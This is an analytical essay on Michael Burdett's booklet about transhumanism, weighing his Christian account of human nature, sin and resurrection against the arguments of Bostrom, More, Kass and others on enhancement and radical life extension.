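# Michael Burdett's Booklet "Technology and the Rise of Transhumanism"

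## What is the booklet, and what does it say transhumanism is?

Grove Books published the theologian Michael Burdett's booklet *Technology and the Rise of Transhumanism: Beyond Genetic Engineering* in 2014 in its Ethics series. Burdett explains transhumanism to church readers and judges it by Christian teaching. Transhumanism is a movement whose supporters believe it is possible and desirable to overcome basic human limits, including ageing, through technology. They want human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities above the healthy norm rather than to cure illness.

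Michael Burdett's *Technology and the Rise of Transhumanism* (2014) is a booklet in the Ethics series from Grove Books, which describes itself as evangelical and Anglican and publishes concise booklets on Christian living and ministry. The series dates from 1973, and each booklet is 28 A5 pages long. The Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for the study of science and religion, describes the standard of writing as rigorous but accessible. Judging by the chapter titles in the library record, the first of Burdett's four chapters introduces enhancement and transhumanism and asks why they matter, the second discusses the ethics of both, the third turns to human nature and "the ends of humanity", and the last relates transhumanism to eschatology, the Christian teaching about the final destiny of human beings and the world. With about seven pages per chapter, Burdett could state positions but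 had little room to defend them.

*Extending human ability through technology*, a free Psephizo blog post announcing the booklet, quotes two long passages, one from the opening and one from the discussion of human nature. Only the titles of the chapters on ethics and eschatology are public, and there seems to be no free full text or review.

Burdett has an unusual background for a theologian. According to the Ian Ramsey Centre's profile, *Michael Burdett*, he holds degrees in civil engineering and in mathematics and physics, worked for several years in aerospace and robotics at a firm with NASA contracts, and completed an Oxford doctorate in theology in 2013. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Wycliffe Hall, Oxford, when the booklet appeared, and is now Associate Professor of Christian Theology at the University of Nottingham. OCTAI's profile of him on Oxford University's website lists the booklet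 among his major works.

### Warwick's implants

Burdett begins with Kevin Warwick, a former professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading who experimented on his own body. In 1998 Warwick put a chip in his arm and used it to operate doors and lights. Later he linked a more sophisticated device to his nervous system and controlled a robotic arm in another country over the internet. Burdett adds that Warwick's wife received a similar device and that the couple "were said to" feel each other's sensations. Warwick's own papers and talks support most of this account, with one correction.

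The 1998 device was a radio-frequency identification tag, the kind of chip found in a contactless entry card. In the 2008 paper *Upgrading Humans via Implants*, Warwick dates the operation to 24 August and describes a capsule 22 millimetres long in his upper left arm. The capsule had no battery, but it picked up enough power from a nearby coil of wire carrying a current to transmit a number. A computer could check the number and open a door or switch on a light. The chip was not connected to Warwick's nerves, and a card in his pocket would have done the same job, although he points out that a card can be lost.

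The second implant was much more serious. On 14 March 2002, surgeons at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford implanted an array of 100 electrodes, four millimetres square, in the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, where it stayed for 96 days. Signals could now travel in both directions. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the blindfolded subject gripped an unseen object with a prosthetic hand, judging the force from sensor readings that the implant fed back into the nerve. Warwick (2007) recalls doing this from Columbia University in New York with the hand in Reading, so Burdett is right about "another country", although the device was a hand. Warwick also steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his fist, and walked blindfolded around a cluttered laboratory using ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap.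 His brain had needed several weeks to recognise the injected pulses, and then five or six minutes to learn to use the new sense. The team removed the array when its connection through the skin wore out, and later tests found no measurable long-term damage.

Burdett goes further than the evidence when he writes that Warwick's wife had a similar device and that the couple "were said to" "feel each other's sensations". Warwick (2007) explains that Irena Warwick did not have an array like his. Electrodes were inserted into her nervous system by microneurography, a technique that uses fine needles to record nerve signals. When she moved her hand three times, he received three pulses, and he calls this a "telegraphic" form of communication. *Thought communication and control* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2004) presents the link as a first step towards communication by thought, which would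 require implants in both people's central nervous systems. Exchanging pulses that can be counted is much less than feeling another person's sensations, and the words "were said to" only partly excuse Burdett's claim. His mistake about the device is understandable, since the 2004 paper's summary describes neural implant technology as connecting both of them.

Warwick is still an example of enhancement because he was healthy, so whatever he gained could not count as treatment. His paper also describes cases that make the boundary between treatment and enhancement harder to draw than the definition suggests. A paralysed patient who moves a cursor with neural signals alone can do something no ordinary person can, and a blind person who receives sonar gains a new sense but remains blind. Warwick then asks why everyone else may not have such an implant if a blind person may.

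### The definition and where it comes from

Burdett turns from Warwick to the activists who, he writes, have begun to call themselves transhumanists. He takes his definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he describes as one of the movement's "lead philosophical gatekeepers". Bostrom defines transhumanism first as an intellectual and cultural movement whose members believe that applied reason can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, above all through widely available technologies that would end ageing and greatly strengthen people's minds, bodies and psychological capacities. Second, he defines it as the study of what such technologies would bring, their dangers and the ethical questions they raise.

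Only the first part of the definition is a creed, and it combines a factual claim with a value judgement. Someone can accept either without the other. A biologist may wish to eliminate ageing but doubt that anyone ever will, while a theologian may think it feasible but object to it. The second part assumes that the technologies will come, but people can accept it without welcoming them. Taken literally, this part would make Burdett's booklet a work of transhumanism, since he too is studying the ethics of enhancement. When he argues against transhumanism, he plainly means the creed.

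Bostrom's wording also appears in the Transhumanist FAQ, a collective document now in its third version, which makes up most of Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*. Humanity+ is an international transhumanist organisation, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. It credits the original definition to the philosopher Max More, who in 1990 described transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. More, Bostrom and several others developed the FAQ in 1998 and 1999, and the association adopted it in 2001. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes then continued to revise it, with contributions from nearly a hundred people.

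Crediting Bostrom is therefore fair shorthand, since he helped write the text. Its collective origin strengthens Burdett's position, because he is answering something close to an agreed statement of the movement rather than one philosopher's opinion. That origin also shows that people had been calling themselves transhumanists for well over a decade by 2014, so the word "begun" puts the start too late.

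The FAQ also defines a posthuman as a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. It might be an artificial intelligence, a human mind copied into a computer, or a person after a long series of smaller augmentations. A transhuman is an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman. Humanity+ considers this concept too vague to determine whether anyone alive qualifies. It adds that nobody can become posthuman at present, which is the main reason so many transhumanists are interested in staying alive until it is possible.

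### Humanism, and the departure from it

Burdett introduces transhumanism through what it shares with humanism. Humanists and transhumanists both value human progress, rational thinking and the flourishing of the species. Humanists pursue these through education, art, politics and culture, while transhumanists seek to change the human organism directly and are willing to go beyond the human altogether.

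Humanity+ describes transhumanism in nearly the same way as Burdett does, as an extension of humanism in which the rational methods that have improved the external world can also improve the body and brain. But Humanity+ also counts freedom, tolerance, democracy and concern for other people as part of the humanist inheritance, and its definition of transhumanism includes making the technologies widely available. Burdett's short comparison leaves out this liberal politics, which makes the movement look more like a project of intellect and power than its members would accept.

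Burdett had made the comparison before, in "Atheism 3.0: From New Atheism to Secular Transhumanism", an October 2013 essay for the *Marginalia Review of Books*. In a passage quoted in Reformed Forum's *Atheism 3.0?*, he adds the value of our present life to the list of shared ideals, and writes that transhumanists want to move past using biotechnology and information technology "for therapeutic purposes alone". He illustrates this distinction between cure and enhancement with Warwick in the booklet's opening, but doesn't state it there. The essay's title suggests that he also saw transhumanism as a successor to the New Atheism. Reformed Forum, a Christian site, itself calls the movement a sci-fi version of the tower of Babel, but Burdett writes nothing so hostile in the booklet's published extracts.

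The other departure concerns evolution. According to Burdett, transhumanists accept that biological and cultural history produced modern human beings, but they want to speed up the next stage through deliberate modification, using nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, rather than leave it to the same pressures. They also believe that humanity has reached a turning point, because no earlier generation had such power over its own development.

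"Evolution" is a loose word here. Natural selection has no aim and changes populations over many generations. Warwick's electrodes changed one man for three months, and his descendants won't inherit that change. Editing embryos' genes would be closer to evolution because later generations could inherit the changes, but it would still be design. Burdett reports the movement faithfully, since More used the same language in 1990, but the word makes a deliberate programme sound like the continuation of a natural process, which is questionable.

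Burdett is less fair when he says that transhumanists urge people to "use any means necessary to enhance ourselves". Max More wanted life-promoting principles and values to guide the process. The definition Burdett has just quoted includes the study of potential dangers, and Humanity+ calls reducing existential risks, those that could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, a top priority. His account of the watershed is more accurate. Humanity+ says that the vast majority of transhumanists expect both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology in less than a hundred years, and that many expect them within the first third of this century, though it concedes that such dates are usually only informed guesses.

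### What transhumanists hope for

The booklet's opening only outlines these hopes. Burdett and the theologian Victoria Lorrimar later gave more detail in *Creatures bound for glory* (2019), where they take from Bostrom three areas of present life that transhumanists want to transcend: lifespan, cognition and emotion.

Transhumanists hope for radical life extension, which means lengthening healthy life by many decades or more by slowing or reversing ageing. Bostrom speaks of hundreds or even thousands of years. He concedes that people show little interest in living longer when surveyed, and suggests that they wrongly picture the extra years as years of decline. Two well-known advocates are Aubrey de Grey, who researches the cellular basis of natural death in the hope of reversing it, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who takes hundreds of pills a day in the hope of living for ever.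 De Grey, Kurzweil and More do not appear in the booklet's online extracts. Other transhumanists regard the body as a dead end and would rather copy the whole brain into computer hardware.

Bostrom thinks the case for improving cognition is almost too obvious to argue, since anyone would like to remember names and faces better, grasp abstract ideas faster or hear more in a piece of music. Burdett and Lorrimar list methods already in use, including small electrical currents through the brain and drugs such as Ritalin and Modafinil, which many students take to stay alert. Interfaces that would give the brain direct access to computer memory, or merge it with artificial intelligence, are further off.

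Emotion is the least clear-cut of the three, since nobody has a good measure of it. The argument is that anger and hatred spoil the lives of those who feel them, and the lives of others when acted on. An obvious worry is that changing emotions would work like soma, the drug that keeps everyone docile in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Burdett and Lorrimar answer on Bostrom's behalf that soma was a crude way to pacify people, and that a better model is the trained monk or yogi, who directs the passions and still enjoys life. Some transhumanists already recommend oxytocin and psilocybin for feelings of comfort, connection and joy.

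Current practice is much closer to medicine. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Elon Musk's company Neuralink to start a pivotal trial of its brain implant. People with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the device remains investigational after work with more than thirty participants. On ageing, National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes a trial in which a man with advanced glaucoma had a substance called ER-100 injected into his eye in April 2026. In October, Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026) reported on an experimental therapy for ageing eye cells.

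Burdett and Lorrimar conclude from the three areas that transhumanists think present human capacities are too poor for people to flourish, so that only a posthuman state would be enough. Bostrom's questions about memory and music do not show this, because a person can live well and still want a better memory. Humanity+ itself writes that people today have opportunities for worthwhile and meaningful lives. The conclusion fits other passages better. According to the FAQ, many transhumanists yearn for intellectual heights as far above any human genius as humans are above other primates, and for freedom from tiredness and petty irritation. It is hard to want all that without finding ordinary life rather deficient. A Christian who believes that created life is good would have little objection to wanting to remember more names, but would seriously disagree that no present human life can go well.

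## How does the booklet's account of human nature answer transhumanism?

Burdett answers transhumanism by explaining what Christians believe a human being is and what human life is for. His argument, in the second passage that Psephizo quotes, has seven steps:

1. Human beings are creatures. They owe their existence to God, and they depend both on God and on the rest of creation, since they cannot live without food, water and air.
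2. Human beings also bear the image of God, which sets them apart from other creatures (Genesis 1.26–27).
3. Christians read this image as a task, as a capacity or as fellowship, but on every reading Christ is its fullest form (2 Corinthians 4.4–6).
4. People reflect the image poorly today, because sin has damaged them. God is conforming them to Christ (Romans 8.29), and they will share in Christ's glory and resurrection at the end of time.
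5. The goal of human life is therefore a relation to God in Christ.
6. Enhancement cannot supply that relation, and it cannot undo sin.
7. Transhumanism therefore cannot bring human beings to their goal.

The first four steps are Christian doctrine, which Burdett states without defending. That is reasonable in a booklet for church readers, but a transhumanist who does not believe in God will reject the first step. The sixth step is most worth testing, because in it Burdett moves from doctrine to a claim about what technology can do.

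The first step, that humans depend on God, is not in itself a reason to refuse an enhancement. Someone who lived for a thousand years, or whose mind ran on a computer, would still need air or electricity, and on Burdett's view would still owe every moment of existence to God. Gerald McKenny, a theologian at the University of Notre Dame, similarly says in an interview with Camosy (2019), *Theologian biotechnology cannot transcend God's ultimate purpose*, that enhancement might make people a little less limited or vulnerable, but they would remain creatures.

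### Three readings of the image

The functional reading treats the image of God as a job that God gives human beings, which is to represent him and look after the world. A farmer who restores exhausted soil is doing that job. The substantialist reading locates the image in something human beings have, usually reason or will. A woman who thinks hard about whether to keep a difficult promise, and then keeps it, is using the capacities that make her like God. The relational reading locates the image in fellowship with God and with other people. A man with advanced dementia can no longer follow an argument, but his family still visits and prays with him, and he bears the image as they do.

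Burdett acknowledges that the substantialist reading brings him closest to transhumanism. Tanner, in *Christ the Key*, describes theologians who place humans above other creatures because of their intelligence and will. Anyone who accepts that ranking has to explain why a posthuman with far greater intelligence wouldn't rank higher than humans, and why people with severe cognitive disabilities don't rank lower. In a chapter of *Humanity 2.0* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian organisation for Christianity and science, Andrew Sloane and Ian Packer say they think all three readings go wrong by treating the image as a quality that individuals possess. They would rather ask what people made in God's image are supposed to do, which is close to the functional reading.

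The other two readings, stewardship and fellowship, are closer to transhumanism than they look. A steward who understood soils and climates better might look after them better. Tanner observes that theologians often turn fellowship back into a human characteristic, sociability, and Burdett does the same when he writes of people's "inherent relationality". Drugs such as oxytocin might strengthen this capacity for relationships.

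Burdett therefore needs his appeal to Christ, which Tanner explains more fully than he had room to. Many early theologians held that the image in Genesis is primarily the second person of the Trinity, the divine Word who became human in Christ, and that God made human beings after that image. Christ is God's image in the way a son is the image of his father, by sharing his nature, while other people are more like portraits, which only resemble the sitter. On this account, extra intelligence might make people resemble God more closely but could never give them God's nature.

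Burdett overstates the agreement among Christian traditions when he writes that they all ground the image of God in Christ. According to Tanner, Augustine rejected this interpretation of Genesis in *On the Trinity* because he thought that human beings are an image of the whole Trinity. He looked for the likeness in the workings of the mind, and at one point suggested that the mind is a better image of God when it knows itself than when it knows God. But in later books he concluded that people are God's image in the full sense only when they see God face to face. This conclusion is close to Burdett's fifth step, although Augustine reaches it differently, and Burdett's argument does not need the claim that all traditions agree.

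### "The human writ large"

Burdett grants transhumanists two points of agreement with Christians. Some Christians locate the image of God in reason or will, and they agree with transhumanists about which features are key to being human. Both groups also believe that people are bound for better things and are already being transformed. He then charges that transhumanism is just "the human writ large", an extension of the human being as mind, reason, information and will. Christians can value all of these, he writes, but only as ways of reflecting God's glory. Their ideal is Christ, whereas he suggests that transhumanists look to "some androgynous human prototype".

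Max More's account of the movement in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* contradicts part of this. He writes that transhumanists do not regard human nature as an end in itself or as having any claim on their allegiance. They hope to become something that the word "human" no longer describes accurately. They typically base moral status on qualities such as sentience, which an animal or a machine might also have. Burdett's phrase fits Bostrom's view better, since Bostrom maintains, as ISCAST notes, that a posthuman would still be human in some way.

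Burdett's "prototype" is wrong. More defends "morphological freedom", the freedom to choose one's own form, and expects transhumanists to want to inhabit different bodies, including virtual ones, and to choose their own emotional changes. He denies that there is any final state of perfection to aim at, and complains that critics who say transhumanists seek one rarely quote a transhumanist saying so. His principles also include ethical self-improvement and more refined emotions, which are missing from Burdett's list of mind, reason, information and will.

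But morphological freedom also supports the rest of the charge. If people should choose their own form, then choosing matters more than any particular form, and the will is as central as Burdett describes. The word "information" is fair as well. According to More, most transhumanists are functionalists, who believe that a mind consists of what its parts do, so the same mind could continue if synthetic parts gradually replaced the neurons. He insists that this is not a belief in a separate soul, because a mind always needs some physical medium, but it still makes the human body optional. Ziegler shows in *Those he also glorified* how far this is from the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to Calvin, which holds that both body and soul belong to the image of God.

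Some secular thinkers share Burdett's suspicion. Like transhumanists, critical posthumanists such as N. Katherine Hayles and Donna Haraway want to leave the traditional category of the human behind, but Burdett and Lorrimar explain that they distance themselves from transhumanism because of its attachment to Enlightenment humanism. Critical posthumanists emphasise people's dependence on other species and on the things people make, while transhumanists emphasise the individual's control. The most persuasive part of Burdett's case is the charge that transhumanists have enlarged one rather narrow picture of the human being, which doesn't depend on Christian belief.

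The deeper disagreement is about who sets the standard for human improvement. More would have each person improve by his or her own standards, but Burdett thinks nobody has the authority to pick the standard. More quotes the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 imagined God telling Adam to fashion himself in whatever shape he preferred. Pico wrote as a Christian, and Adam's choices included rebirth into "the higher forms, which are divine", so Burdett's readers cannot dismiss self-making as foreign to their own tradition. In Romans, however, Paul describes people receiving a form that already exists in Christ.

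### Sin and moral enhancement

Burdett's boldest claim is that no amount of enhancement can contend with sin. A reader tested this claim in the comments under the Psephizo post by asking why, if devices can connect to the central nervous system, the Church couldn't produce an "anti-sin chip" that prevented any sinful behaviour. The reader argued that the chip would surely make its user more Christ-like, and that although it might remove free will, the decision to have it implanted could be free. The reader didn't recommend the chip, and thought it sounded like a Christian dystopia.

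The chip is crude because it would stop a man from hitting his brother but leave him full of hatred, and in the Sermon on the Mount Jesus condemns anger as well as murder. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have a more serious proposal. According to ISCAST's summary, they argue that people have changed their way of life so radically that civilisation is at risk, and that they now need biotechnology to adapt themselves psychologically and morally. This kind of moral enhancement could change motives. If a drug weakened the man's hatred, he would no longer want to hit his brother, and it is hard to deny that he would be a better brother.

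Burdett can reply that likeness to Christ is more than correct behaviour or even good motives. In the extract, people come to reflect God's glory by living in relation to Christ and following him. On this understanding, sin is a broken relation with God as well as a set of bad habits. A drug that made the man kind would not obtain forgiveness for what he had already done or give him faith. Ziegler argues similarly that sin would accompany any transhuman existence. He thinks someone could deny this only by reducing sin to the problems of being a finite biological creature.

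This reply succeeds on Christian terms. Someone who doesn't believe in God sees no broken relation with God to repair, and may think a kinder population is enough. Even for Christians, the reply does not justify Burdett's wording. He mentions the fruits of the Spirit as signs that a person reflects Christ, and Paul's list of them in Galatians includes patience, gentleness and self-control, which moral enhancement might strengthen. McKenny tells Camosy that mitigating the effects of sin does not defy God's will, and Sloane and Packer, in the ISCAST paper, accept that technology can provide partial and provisional remedies for those effects. Burdett should have written that enhancement cannot cure sin. Whether it could reduce some of the harm sin causes is partly a question for experiment.

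The theologian and bioethicist Paschal Corby would concede less. ISCAST quotes his view that love is central to morality and that technology cannot engineer it. No device can love on a person's behalf, but medicine can remove obstacles to love. If a drug helps a mother recover from postnatal depression and begin to enjoy her baby, her love for the child is no less genuine.

Burdett's later work also makes it harder to set Christ against technology. Burdett and Lorrimar regard God's action and human action in people's development as complementary and "in no way competitive". If that is right, God could make someone more patient through a medicine as well as through a wise friend. Christian transhumanists build on this kind of thought. According to the chapter about them in the ISCAST paper, new technologies will move humanity closer to the likeness of God, but they fall short of perfect sanctification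 and grace remains vital. There are good reasons to doubt this optimism, but saying that only Christ can redeem does not answer Christian transhumanists, who already believe it.

### What are people worth now?

Burdett writes that a true human being, "what a human ought to be and is becoming", is possible only in relation to God in Christ. This raises the question of what people are worth before they become truly human. McKenny raised the same question about the theologian Kathryn Tanner's account of the image of God, which resembles Burdett's and cites the same verses from Romans and 2 Corinthians.

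Tanner finds human nature theologically interesting because it has no fixed definition and is open to radical transformation. In her view, humans image God by receiving what is not their own, so they must be capable of being remade. She calls this "exaggerated plasticity", a phrase quoted in The Christian Century. McKenny objected to her account in *Biotechnology and the Normative Significance of Human Nature* (2013). Burdett and Lorrimar report that he argued she places human worth entirely in what people might become rather than in what they are now, and that he called the result a "transhumanist theology". Transhumanists also tend to measure the present human being against a future one. *The Wrong Key*, a review in First Things, also questions whether Tanner does justice to the integrity of the human creature.

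Burdett and Lorrimar defend Tanner in a footnote. They read her as saying that people already have worth because God has given them the openness that transformation requires, and that their present failure to flourish comes from sin, not from the nature God created. McKenny could answer that openness is valuable only for what it makes possible, so people's present worth still depends on their future. But Tanner's own text contains a better defence. She writes that everything God creates images God in a weak sense simply by existing and having the qualities it has, and that human beings may do so more fully because they can reason. That gives people some worth before any transformation begins. The plasticity she describes is also narrower than the transhumanist kind. Ziegler stresses that she means openness to God in particular, which is different from openness to any redesign a person might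 want.

McKenny later proposed in *Biotechnology, Human Nature, and Christian Ethics* (2018) that God gave human beings their particular biological characteristics because these suit them for life with God and with one another. He acknowledges that Tanner and the Swiss theologian Karl Barth strongly influenced this position. He still disputes Tanner's case for plasticity elsewhere in the book, but he seems to have come to think her account of the image could be repaired.

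His objection partly applies to Burdett. Phrases such as "the real human" suggest that everyone alive is unfinished, and they are especially awkward for people who have no faith in Christ. But Burdett's first two steps already give people standing, because God created them freely and generously and they bear the divine image even when they reflect it badly. Burdett also blames the damage on sin, whereas a transhumanist would blame biology.

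The extract gives no reason for valuing human nature in its present, fragile state, but McKenny does in the interview with Camosy. He agrees that the worth of human nature does not lie only in its present state, but points out that Christ took on this limited and vulnerable nature. Burdett holds the same doctrine, calling Christ "God in human form", but uses it only to describe the goal. The objection would have had little force if he had also used it to describe the starting point. Burdett and Lorrimar partly make up for this by insisting that people can flourish here and now.

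### From "not salvation" to "wrong"

If the reader accepts the doctrine, Burdett's argument establishes that enhancement is not salvation. Few of his opponents would dispute that. Max More presents transhumanism as a philosophy of life without supernatural belief, and transhumanists like him don't offer to reconcile anyone with God. The conclusion is useful mainly to Christians who might be tempted to expect technology to provide what their faith promises from God.

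An enhancement can fail to save people from sin without being wrong. Another commenter on the Psephizo post remarked that a simple pair of glasses is the most obvious body modification. Glasses do not save anyone from sin, but Christians do not consider it sinful to wear them. To condemn an enhancement, Burdett would need a further premise, for example that people who use it put it in God's place, or that it damages their relations with others. The published extract contains neither premise. It even suggests that some enhancements could be good, because Burdett allows that reason and will are good when people use them to reflect God's glory. A doctor who took a safe drug to remember her patients' histories, and treated them better as a result, would seem to meet that condition.

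Ziegler treats the question as open for this reason. Setting aside transhumanists' hopes of salvation, he asks whether enhancement differs in principle from other human development, cultural or technological. Each technique may bring new temptations and new chances to serve God, and he wants Christians to examine the economic and political interests behind it too. He is suspicious of any enhancement that ignores people's need for fellowship. This test is more practical than Burdett's because one could apply it to a particular drug or implant.

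Other theologians have also struggled to derive a prohibition on enhancement from the doctrine of human nature. Jong, in *On biotechnology, theology, and the human sciences*, grants that there may be very good Christian reasons to oppose enhancement but finds them hard to identify. In *Review of Biotechnology, Human Nature, and Christian Ethics*, from the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, Joseph Dunne reports McKenny's conclusion that neither Tanner's nor Barth's account rules out the possibility that altering human biology might contribute to life with God. Dunne complains that such permissions are not described fully enough, and would have liked to know how an enhancement could glorify God.

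## Does the argument rule out enhancement or a much longer life?

Judging by Burdett's other work, the argument rules out neither. The free online extracts from the booklet omit its chapters on ethics and eschatology, so this answer rests on his book *Eschatology and the Technological Future* (2015) and his 2019 article with Lorrimar, *Creatures bound for glory*. The book's main argument already appears in his Oxford thesis, *The God of possibility and promise* (2012), so he held these views when he wrote the booklet, though he may not have repeated them there.

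### Two kinds of future

Burdett follows the theologians Jürgen Moltmann and Ted Peters in distinguishing two kinds of future. Futurum develops out of present conditions and forces. Adventus arrives from ahead, and for Christians it comes from God as the fulfilment of a promise. A prisoner's release date resembles futurum because it follows from the sentence, while a pardon is more like adventus because someone outside the prison has to grant it. Moltmann cites Revelation 1.4, which describes God as the one who is, who was and who "is to come", where a reader would expect "who will be". The Christian ethicist Gilbert Meilaender repeats the point in his New Atlantis essay *Biotech Enhancement and the History of Redemption* (2015).

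Burdett places transhumanist futures in futurum after examining Kurzweil, Bostrom and the cosmologist Martin Rees. According to Matthew Eppinette's review of *Eschatology and the Technological Future* in the journal *Themelios*, Burdett finds that all three consider human beings malleable and see the future as entirely a product of the past. They may hope to overcome death, but with tools that people develop from what exists now. Burdett also traces how a future that God brings about gave way to one that people build, from Francis Bacon and the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov through American utopias and science fiction.

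A transhumanist could accept this classification and ask what is wrong with it, since someone who doesn't believe in God has only the present to build with. Burdett answers that such a future can't contain anything radically new, and so offers less hope. That depends on what "new" means. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, admits that posthuman life would soon go beyond what anyone can now imagine, so a future that grows out of the present could still astonish everyone, though it could not exceed the powers the world already contains. The difference is clearest for the dead. A cure for ageing in 2060 would do nothing for a child who died of diphtheria in 1890, whereas Christians hope that God will raise her. Fedorov tried to close this gap, and his modern followers, as Villegas (2023) explains in *The Desire to Upload*, want to resurrect their ancestors themselves.

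Calling something futurum doesn't condemn it, either. Penicillin grew out of the present too, and few Christians object to it.

### Living longer, uploading and rising from the dead

Radical life extension would leave people in their bodies, and each would remain the same living person. De Grey hopes that each treatment will keep people alive long enough to receive the next, which he calls "longevity escape velocity". This would not make anyone immortal, because people could still die in accidents.

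Uploading, which means copying a brain into a computer, is more drastic. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information, carried by matter that is always changing anyway, so uploading could preserve the person. Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, object that this view reduces the body to clothing or a husk. They compare it with two ancient heresies, docetism (the belief that Christ only seemed to have a body) and gnosticism (the belief that a divine spark lies trapped in matter). They add that transhumanists who reject the supernatural have in effect invented a supernatural realm made of information, where the mind escapes decay.

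Burdett and Leung are right that uploading gives the human body little value, but their comparison with gnosticism goes too far. An upload would need hardware, so the person would exchange one kind of matter for another. Patheos' *Radical Life Extension?* remarks that an upload would last only as long as the battery stayed charged. Some of Burdett and Leung's evidence comes from transhumanist art, including a version of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robotic hand, but a picture is weak evidence of what anyone believes about matter. Copying is a more serious problem for uploading. If the process copied a woman's mind and left her alive and well, she would have little reason to think that she could now die without losing anything.

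Resurrection is God's act, and Meilaender quotes the theologian Robert Song's view that the risen body "cannot be the end product of human manipulation". The whole person lives again, including the body, and something of the old body remains. In John's Gospel, for example, the risen Jesus still has the marks of the nails and the spear. Meilaender compares the change to gutting and rebuilding a house rather than putting up a new one. He hesitantly wonders whether a daughter with Down syndrome would lose the condition in the new creation, since it has shaped the person her parents love.

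Christians also have a problem about identity. A body that decayed centuries ago leaves nothing to repair, so the person God raises might seem to be a replica. Christians can answer that God made the person and can be trusted to restore that same person. Uploaders have no comparable answer, though the Christian answer will satisfy only people who already believe in God.

In an extract quoted by Psephizo, the booklet places glorified humanity in "a thoroughly redeemed creation", so Burdett hopes for more than the survival of individuals. A longevity drug for humans would do nothing for other animals. But some transhumanists care about other animals too. Bostrom imagines a posthuman who works to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and David Pearce, a co-founder of Humanity+, wants technology to end suffering throughout the living world. They differ from Burdett mainly over who could bring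 this about.

Resurrection also comes after death, while the technologies are meant to postpone or avoid it. In *Death and glory in techno scientific societies*, a short account of his current research, Burdett argues that eternal life can be called glorified only if it has passed through death, and that obsessively avoiding death harms human flourishing. Bjork goes further in *Will Transhumanism Solve Death?* and considers it unbiblical to treat physical death as a problem for technology to solve. Taken strictly, that would count against heart surgery. Burdett's version is easier to defend because the word "obsessively" excludes things like taking a daily pill for blood pressure. It may still apply to someone who arranges every meal and friendship around his own survival.

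### Creatures bound for glory

Burdett and Lorrimar compare what the parties to the enhancement debate think a good life is. Transhumanists find present life deficient, and Bostrom has called human nature "a half-baked beginning". Leon Kass, Michael Sandel and Francis Fukuyama, who all served on the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, are on the other side.

Kass defends human limits because he thinks the best things in life, including seriousness, the love of beauty and the ties between parents and children, depend on them. Sandel objects that the drive for mastery makes people forget that their talents are gifts. He also fears that people who alter themselves to fit the world will stop trying to improve it. For example, a hospital has less reason to shorten its exhausted nurses' shifts if they take a drug to stay awake. Fukuyama argues that democratic equality rests on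 a human nature that everyone shares, and he worries that enhancement might divide it.

Kass identifies the weakness in Sandel's position. In a lecture that The New Atlantis published as *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), he points out that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, so people can't use gratitude alone to decide which gifts to keep. He concludes that some features of human nature must be good in themselves. Burdett and Lorrimar, who call all three men secular humanists, reply that such thinkers struggle to say what is natural and why being natural makes something good, because they have no God to give it worth. The label fits Kass badly, since in the same lecture he describes human beings as creatures "made in God's image".

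Burdett and Lorrimar want Christians to hold together two beliefs about human beings. The first, creaturehood, is that God made people, who are therefore dependent, limited and good. The second, deification, is that God's grace raises people to share in God's own life. Christians who think only of creaturehood may treat every present limit as sacred, while thinking only of deification may lead them to treat present life as raw material. Burdett and Lorrimar use the phrase "creatures bound for glory" to guard against both mistakes.

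They argue that people can flourish with the nature they have, so nobody is obliged to enhance it. But God also made people to create and to grow, so changing their nature isn't wrong in itself. Technology may improve the futurum, while the adventus comes by grace alone. Enhancements are therefore "neither categorically prohibited nor imperative", and Christians must judge them case by case, as they judge other technologies.

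This fills a gap in the booklet's extract, where Burdett shows that enhancement can't save anyone but doesn't say whether people may use it. The problem is that the same verdict would also apply to motorcycles.

### A drug that adds fifty healthy years

Suppose a company sells a pill that has no side effects. People who take it once, at forty, keep the health of a forty-year-old until they are ninety, then age in the usual way and die at about 130.

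Bostrom would recommend a much longer life to most people. He suspects that many who say they don't want one would change their minds if they were offered a pill that worked. In one survey he cites, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress. A woman who took the pill would probably count as posthuman by his definition, because she would stay healthy far longer than anyone can today, even if she spent the extra years in an ordinary job such as teaching geography. Bostrom leaves cost and social consequences out of this paper, so he is judging only whether the longer life would be good for her. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) adds that transhumanists want enhancements to be widely available and individuals to have broad freedom to choose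 among them.

Kass discusses almost the same case and concedes that it would be hard to object if one person chose three more healthy decades, but he thinks everyone might lose if millions did the same. He compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer gains by adding a cow to the shared pasture until the grass is gone. For example, if head teachers stayed in their jobs for eighty years, their deputies might have to wait until age ninety for promotion.

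Another of Kass's objections has less force here. First Things' *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)* quotes his view that a gradual descent into frailty "weans us from attachment to life" and makes death easier to accept. People who took this pill would still grow frail, only fifty years later. The objection would be stronger against a drug that kept them vigorous until the day they died. Kass's complaint that mental enhancers break the link between effort and achievement doesn't apply very well either, because people can't stay forty through effort.

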